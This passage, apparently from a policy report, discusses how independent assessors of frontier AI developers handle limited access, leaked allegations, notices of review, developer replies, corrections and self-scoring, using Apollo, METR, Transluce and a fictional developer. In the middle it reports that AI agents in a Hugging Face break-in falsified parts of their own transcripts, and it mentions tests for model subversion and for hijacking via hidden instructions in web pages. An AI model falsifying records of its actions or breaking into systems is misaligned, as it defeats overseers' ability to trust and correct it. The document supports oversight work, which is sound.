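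OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers.

Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Faisal (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* and adds that Chen was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going".

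Both sides agree on the pilot's purpose and its four topics, and that Apollo was to get non-public access. Neither disputes that they were still discussing access in early December. They disagree about how much OpenAI was offering, and about whether Apollo went public to inform people or to gain an advantage in the talks.

The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access. OpenAI might have offered one part of one model's training as a first step, and Apollo might have taken that to be the whole offer. Chen, as quoted, didn't say what the initial access was or deny that it was that narrow. If it was, it seems inconsistent with the published promise of "models" in the plural, although the word "selected" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion.

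Two separate complaints concern access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, so that shortfall is not evidence that OpenAI broke its word. Meinke has since claimed that OpenAI is offering less access than its published terms provide for.

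A narrow assessment can still be useful if its conclusions are equally narrow. METR's first assessment under the same programme concentrates on a single training run, OpenAI's largest yet of its kind, and OpenAI said so in advance. Apollo is allegedly limited to one part of a model's training, and nobody can learn from that whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. If Meinke is right and nothing changes, Apollo should decline to reach a conclusion on that claim, because saying it "found no subversion" would be true but misleading.

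Apollo's complaint is an allegation by an interested party. Apollo sells evaluations, and on September 29 it said it was moving towards becoming an embedded evaluator. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources or influence on decisions. Apollo would therefore gain from wider access, and blaming OpenAI in advance could protect its reputation if its reports turn out thin. But Apollo also risked offending a company it has worked with repeatedly and still depends on for access, so it is less likely to have invented the complaint.

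OpenAI has just as much at stake because, according to Faisal, it cites outside assessors such as Apollo when it argues against government-led oversight. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but her comment doesn't address the scope of the pilot.

The safety group Nightingale sides with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it argues that OpenAI is offering less access than it announced and that this access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Any expert can check the second point, a judgement about method, against the list of claims. Nightingale's memo adds little evidence for the first point unless the group has seen the offer for itself.

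The signed agreement and a dated list of Apollo's requests, with OpenAI's answers, would probably settle the matter. Until one side produces them, another assessor should ask both sides for them and qualify any rating that gave OpenAI credit for Apollo's access. It would be premature to conclude that the withheld evidence would count against OpenAI, because the talks are continuing and a developer might reasonably widen access in steps. There would be more reason to conclude this if OpenAI were still refusing near the end of the four months, since Apollo's staff are meant to work on OpenAI's premises, where the risk of a leak is easier to control.

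### Assessors who depend on voluntary access

An assessor that needs the developer's permission to work has a reason to be lenient, as METR acknowledged about its Hugging Face report. Brundage and colleagues note that contracts for non-public access are usually custom-made, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

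The best evidence on softened conclusions comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, with 473 factories that had to be audited by private firms. About half kept the usual system, in which a factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

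The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. It tested changes to who chooses and pays the auditor, in factories that had no right to keep auditors out. An AI assessor can lose its access even if it takes no money from the developer.

Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI shows how much an assessor can still depend on the developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment for the six-week project. But OpenAI must approve the embedded staff, decides whether to grant extra access, and can request redactions. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If its worst finding concerns one of them, the public report will have to leave it out, and readers shouldn't mistake the omission for a clean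 result.

Transluce also negotiated some useful protections. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. This resembles ISA 705's rule about telling the board, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment and may keep what it learns private.

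Apollo also has the right to explain its limits publicly. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but perhaps not whether it concerns a trivial detail or a serious accusation.

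Apollo's public complaint suggests that assessors who depend on developers don't always stay quiet. But one complaint can't show how common silence is, because outsiders never hear from assessors who decide not to complain.

To reduce the pressure, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, illustrates the case for waiting periods, because an assessor that might one day sell itself to the developer could lose that sale as well as its contract. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

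*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. A fixed schedule makes it harder for an assessor to delay bad news until after a product launch, and readers can see when a report is late. But a developer can still end a voluntary arrangement. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, so that a developer that refused access would lose sales.

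An assessor can also protect itself by agreeing with the developer, before work starts, on the minimum evidence each conclusion needs and what the assessor will publish if the developer doesn't provide it. The developer then knows the consequences of withholding evidence, and the assessor doesn't have to decide how blunt to be while hoping the developer will invite it back.

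## Issuing warnings, publishing findings and correcting them

An assessor has to word a notice of review so that every sentence stays accurate even if the allegation behind it proves false.

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional developer, released a model called Larkfield 5 on March 2. Its safety policy requires a hijacking test before each release, to check whether outsiders can take control of the model by hiding instructions in web pages it reads. On March 10 an assessor receives a leak suggesting that Larkfield skipped the test. Its notice, published on March 15, might say:

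| Part of the notice | Example wording |
| --- | --- |
| The claim | "We are examining a claim that Larkfield released Larkfield 5 without the hijacking test its policy requires" |
| Type of source | "A non-public document, which we are not describing further" |
| What we have checked | "The document's format and dates match others we know to be genuine" |
| What we have not checked | "We have not seen the test logs" |
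| Conclusion at risk | "Our B rating for testing before release. Our other ratings do not depend on this claim" |
| Developer's reply | "Larkfield completes all required testing before every release" |
| Evidence that would settle it | "Logs of every safety test on the final version before March 2" |
| Expiry date | "April 14" |

Readers need to know what an assessor has not checked so they can judge how seriously to take the rest of the warning, though the assessor may be tempted to leave this out because it makes the warning look weak. If the assessor also names the evidence that would settle the matter, Larkfield can settle it by providing that evidence, and the assessor will find it harder to ask for something else once Larkfield has provided the logs.

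The assessor should also record its exact probability on the day it publishes the notice, but release the figure only when the notice closes, because some readers would probably treat a figure like "40%" as a measurement if it were published immediately.

### How long a notice should last

Credit rating agencies often aim to finish a review, such as an S&P CreditWatch listing, within about 90 days. AI developers can replace a model faster than that. In September 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra and had planned to release its successor in October. If a developer releases a model every six weeks, its customers could be using a model two releases newer by the time a 90-day review ends.

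Conclusions about AI go out of date quickly even without a new allegation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between February 16 and March 16. METR published it on May 19, when its newest evidence was about nine weeks old.

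A shorter deadline makes mistakes more likely. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in began with two days at OpenAI in late July. By the end of that visit, METR had transcripts of only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. The investigators did not yet know that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit, in mid-August, that it was an agent's name. METR published on August 26, four weeks after agreeing on the scope with OpenAI.

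Thirty days therefore seems a reasonable default when the developer cooperates, though one investigation is weak evidence for any particular number. The assessor could extend this period once if it publishes its reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change quickly, such as how a model answers requests, more often than things that change slowly, such as safety culture. Notices could follow the same principle, because an assessor can test a claim about a public model in days, but a claim that managers punish dissent may take months to test.

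A short deadline would also be less risky if assessors already had access. With the employee-like access that GovAI recommends, an assessor might look up a test log in an afternoon instead of spending three weeks negotiating for it.

When a notice expires, the assessor should confirm the rating, change it, or say that it could not settle the matter. If that is because the developer withheld the logs, the assessor should qualify the rating, so that a developer cannot remove doubts about its rating by waiting for the notice to expire.

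### A leak from day 0 to closure

The Larkfield case uses the thresholds from the earlier example: 2% for a private inquiry, 20% for a notice of review, 50% for a downgrade and 80% for a public finding of deception. The assessor again starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9. The likelihood ratios are illustrative.

| Day | What the assessor learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability | What it may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
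| 0 | An anonymous sender supplies a screenshot of a release checklist, with the test marked "not run" | 2 | 18% | Ask Larkfield privately |
| 3 | The sender supplies the original file, which matches genuine documents | 3 | 40% | Issue a notice of review |
| 5 | Larkfield issues a general denial | 1 | 40% | Publish the notice with the reply |
| 12 | A second employee, who saw the test schedule independently, says the test wasn't on it | 3 | 67% | Downgrade, or wait for the logs |
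| 19, first ending | The logs contain no hijacking test, and a manager signed a waiver | 25 | 98% | Downgrade and publish the finding |
| 19, second ending | The logs show that the test took place in a different system | 1/50 | 4% | Lift the notice |

On day 0 the assessor saves copies of Larkfield's public pages and asks Larkfield for all release checklists and test logs from the past six months. The request is broad enough not to reveal which document leaked. On day 3 the assessor sends Larkfield a draft notice and gives it 48 hours to reply.

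By day 12 the evidence justifies a downgrade, but Larkfield has agreed to show the logs a week later. If there is a 10% chance that the harm will occur before then, the expected loss is 16.7 from downgrading immediately and 3.3 from waiting. The assessor therefore waits, but updates the notice to mention the new witness in general terms and to say that any change in the rating will probably be downward.

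**Suppose the logs confirm the claim.** Two of the assessor's staff read the logs at Larkfield's office. They find no hijacking test of the final version, but they do find a waiver that a manager signed to keep the launch on schedule. Larkfield gets two days to correct factual errors. On day 21 the assessor lowers the rating and publishes its finding that Larkfield skipped the test.

Larkfield then runs the test, and the model passes. The assessor should report this clearly, because it is good news for customers. But the downgrade stands, since the rating concerned whether Larkfield tests its models before release.

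Whether a company lied is a separate question from whether its statement was false. Larkfield's published safety report falsely said that the company had completed every required test. Suppose the assessor thinks it 60% likely that whoever approved that sentence knew about the waiver. That is not enough to publish a finding that Larkfield lied, but the assessor can publish the sentence alongside what the logs show. It can also refer the case to a regulator with the power to demand internal emails.

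Suppose the logs refute the claim. Engineers ran the test on February 26 in a new testing system. The leaked checklist and the schedule came from the old system, which the engineers had stopped using. The checklist was genuine and the second employee told the truth, but the evidence from both supported the wrong conclusion.

At 4%, the assessor can lift the notice but should keep asking questions. On day 20 it confirms that the tested and released models have the same hash. If a match is five times less likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the probability falls to 0.8%, and the assessor closes the inquiry. On day 21 it publishes a correction explaining the two systems. The assessor followed its rule throughout, but it should still record the notice as a false alarm.

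If the missing test had concerned biological weapons, the lower thresholds for catastrophic harm would have allowed a notice on day 0. They would technically have allowed a downgrade too, since 18% is above the 9% threshold. But an anonymous screenshot is weak evidence for a downgrade, so the assessor should spend the first hours trying to authenticate it.

### The right of reply and its limits

Brundage and colleagues propose that a developer be able to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points in an audit. The auditor would record the replies and, where appropriate, include them in the final report. Unresolved disputes would go to a process such as arbitration.

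A company given the right to correct facts can end up influencing the whole report. OpenAI commented on drafts of METR's report on August 2, 12, 20 and 24. In response, METR corrected facts but also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. It also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Other assessors should also mark their paraphrases and state whether the company removed anything important.

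One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called for the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. The NTSB lets aircraft makers help establish the facts but keeps them out of its analysis. This is a good model for a right of reply, though an AI assessor would need a law or a firm contract to enforce it.

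An assessor's contractual right to publish can also depend on what it tested. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators of OpenAI's models could publish without prior approval after release if they had independently tested the deployed model. That term would not cover a problem in a version that OpenAI never released.

Sometimes a developer responds to criticism by revising the document under review. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. In a staff survey, for example, Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published two reviews, one of the original and one that anticipated the changes, and told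 readers to rely on the first.

METR (2026) also published two dated versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for that earlier review. Keeping both versions gives the developer credit for improving its argument and keeps the weakness of its first attempt visible.

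Forty-eight hours and one round of comments should usually be enough for a notice of review. The assessor should publish the developer's reply in full if it is short and contains nothing dangerous, but should never give the developer a veto.

### Private notice and referral to regulators

Publishing some findings would help people misuse a model. If a tester discovers a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer needs to see the prompt but the public does not. Security researchers have long given companies time to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

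An AI assessor can warn the developer first and set a deadline for publishing the finding. Without a deadline, the developer could keep the finding private indefinitely and would have little reason to hurry. If customers are in danger in the meantime, the assessor can tell them that the model has a serious weakness without describing how to exploit it. If those details would still be dangerous after the deadline, the assessor should leave them out and publish that the weakness exists and whether the developer has fixed it.

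Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a redacted version or a summary, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair.

An assessor should refer a matter to a regulator when resolving it requires powers the assessor lacks, or when the danger is too urgent for an ordinary review. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers, so an assessor can use that channel without a special arrangement. The referral should separate what the assessor has verified from what it has only heard, as a public notice would. The assessor should normally tell the developer about the referral, unless this could endanger a source or lead somebody to destroy evidence.

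### The risk of a defamation suit

An assessor that publishes a false accusation may have to defend it in court. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The largest AI developers would probably count as public figures in a dispute about safety. In England, the publisher usually has to prove that the statement was substantially true or rely on another defence, such as public interest, but a company can sue only over serious financial loss.

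Attributing an allegation to someone else generally doesn't protect whoever repeats it. This is another reason to write "we can no longer vouch for this rating" instead of "an insider says Larkfield cheated".

Credit rating agencies offer a precedent. Moody's published an article that gave a Colorado school district's bonds a negative outlook, although the district had not hired it to rate them. The district sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's because the district had not identified a specific false statement of fact in the article. An assessor's overall judgement might get similar protection, but a statement that no test took place would not, because a court can check whether it is true.

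Even a failed lawsuit can bankrupt a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may refuse to assess the riskiest systems because a developer could sue over good-faith findings that hurt its share price. They recommend legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but not blanket immunity. Without waiting for legislation, developers could promise not to retaliate. Until they do, an assessor's best defence against a charge of recklessness is probably a dated record of its checks.

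### Whether corrections repair the damage

A correction should reach everyone who saw the warning. The assessor should publish it in the same place, send it to the same mailing list and reporters, and give it an equally direct headline. The assessor should also keep the original notice online with the correction at the top, because deleting the notice would hide the mistake.

A correction that says only that a claim was false is weak. In an experiment about an unexplained event, Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found that giving people another cause for the event corrected false beliefs significantly better than a denial did, even when strong evidence supported the denial. The assessor in the Larkfield case should therefore explain that the checklist said "not run" because engineers had moved the test to a new system.

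The assessor should also issue the correction itself. Ransden, Roschke and Gillmor (2023) showed people simulated Twitter feeds containing a false news report. A retraction by the original outlet made their beliefs more accurate than a challenge from someone else did. Trust in the outlet fell, but this effect was small compared with the gain in accuracy. An assessor may therefore lose less credibility by admitting a mistake than it fears.

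Studies disagree about whether a person's reputation recovers after a false accusation is corrected. In four hiring experiments, *Guilty when proven innocent* (2025) found that refuting a false accusation raised trust in a job applicant but might not fully restore it. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024) used mock social media posts about fictional politicians. People rated candidates who had faced a corrected accusation lower than those who had faced none, both immediately and up to two days later.

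In two other studies, reported in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, exoneration completely restored an accused scientist's credibility. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, gave people 27 statements about a fictional man, John, including an accusation such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and later retracted the accusation. People fully discounted the retracted accusation in two of the three experiments, but it still hurt John's image in the other.

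Prior suspicion may explain some of the disagreement. Mickelberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which a corrected allegation continued to hurt a fictional politician only among people who supported the other party. Readers who already distrust AI companies may likewise remember the warning about Larkfield and discount the correction.

These experiments were about people the participants had never met, and none measured whether a company won back lost customers. An assessor should assume that a correction repairs much of the harm from a false alarm but perhaps not all of it, and should count the rest when weighing the risk of a false alarm.

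### Whether developers act on outside findings

The value of a warning depends partly on what the developer does next. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, gives the broadest count so far. Stephen Casper, who also led the critique of evidence-based AI policy, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

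The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for a specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Among the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

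The 14% of serious findings counted as receiving a response is closer to a minimum for how often developers act, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Developers did not necessarily ignore the other 86%. The true rate of action could be much higher than 14%, but outsiders have no way to check.

Such a count would miss some decisions to change course. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after misalignment incidents. It is hard to say how much outside investigators, who had examined some of those incidents, contributed to the decisions. Anthropic's expected revision of its risk report would not count either, because it changes a document and not a model or safeguard.

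OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses within a week of Vox's first article, so public exposure can work quickly. But changing a contract is much easier than retraining a model, and the employees whose money was at stake were a sympathetic group.

The Belfer Center analysis concludes that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes could make companies more consistent. An assessor can adopt a simple version without waiting for a law. When it publishes a finding, it can ask the developer what will change and by when, publish the answer, and report the result after the deadline.

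### Scoring the assessor's own record

An assessor that grades other organisations should keep a public record of its own mistakes. It needs to log every serious allegation it receives, including those it sets aside, so that it can find the warnings it should have issued as well as its false alarms.

Each entry should contain the date, the exact claim, the probability, the action taken and the evidence that would settle the question. Cotra points out that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, so the assessor has to put some claims into a checkable form itself. For example, it should record "Larkfield released version 5 without the hijacking test" rather than "Larkfield is careless", which evidence could never clearly settle.

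Once the outcome is known, the assessor can compute a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The 40% estimate behind the Larkfield notice would score (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36, if the claim proved true, and 0.4², or 0.16, if it proved false. Giving every claim a 50% probability would average 0.25, so an assessor with a higher average would have done better without trying to tell the claims apart.

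The assessor should also check whether its percentages match how often claims prove true. If it gives 20 separate claims a 40% chance of being true, about eight should prove true, though luck could easily produce anything from four to 12. If only two did, that would suggest the assessor believes accusers too readily. A small assessor might need years to collect 20 such cases, so several assessors could pool their records.

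An AI assessor should score each warning by whether its claim was true, and let an outsider judge the closed cases. A credit agency, by contrast, decides for itself whether its warnings end in downgrades. A second assessor could also estimate probabilities from a sample of the same files without seeing the first assessor's estimates. Comparing the two sets would show how closely the assessors agree, which Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring.

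An annual report could give the number of notices, false alarms, missed warnings and unresolved cases, with the average Brier score. The assessor should calculate the score twice, once as if all the unresolved claims were true and once as if all were false, so that it can't improve its record by leaving awkward cases open.

The assessor should also report its delays. In the confirmed version of the Larkfield case, the notice took five days and the downgrade took 21. For missed warnings, the assessor should count from the day the evidence became available, even if nobody on its staff had read it. By that measure, S&P's delay in spotting Enron's dealings with its finance chief began when Enron filed its proxy statement, not when the Wall Street Journal published its story.

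### How developers and accusers could game the system

Larkfield could release a new model, Larkfield 6, and argue that a notice about Larkfield 5 no longer matters. The assessor should reply that the allegation concerns how Larkfield tests its models, and keep the notice until it has evidence that the practice has changed. A developer that learns which tests affect its rating may also concentrate on those and neglect the rest. The assessor can make this harder by publishing its general criteria but varying the specific checks.

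Developers can also use the reply period to release a more favorable account first. The assessor can prepare its notice before asking for comment, and publish early if the developer tries this. Developers can influence assessors more subtly through funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 documents that developers published about their models. Developers did 68% of those evaluations internally, and funded some of the outside evaluators whose work they cited. An assessor should therefore disclose any funding from a developer in every notice about that developer.

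Someone who wants to spoil a product launch could send the assessor a plausible leak the day before, hoping the assessor will publish it without checking. The approaching launch may be a good reason to work faster, since customers will soon rely on the model, but it doesn't make the leak more likely to be true. The assessor can ask the developer about the leak at once and publish a notice only if the evidence reaches the usual threshold.

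Accusers could also study the assessor's published methods to learn what evidence to forge. If an assessor announced that a document in a certain format would double its odds that an accusation was true, a forger would know what to produce. The assessor should publish its action thresholds and the general kinds of evidence it values, but keep its authentication checks private and let an outside reviewer inspect them.

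Complainants can also keep a developer permanently under review by making a stream of small complaints. The assessor can refuse to issue a notice unless the claim, if true, would change a published conclusion, and can combine related claims into one review. It should also record how often each repeat source is right, though even an unreliable source may occasionally have a genuine document.

Some accusers may want to profit from a notice, for example by betting that the developer's shares will fall. The assessor should bar its staff from trading in companies it assesses, limit who sees a draft, and release each notice to everyone at the same time. The developer will still see the draft early, because it needs time to reply, so the assessor should record when it sent the draft and to whom.
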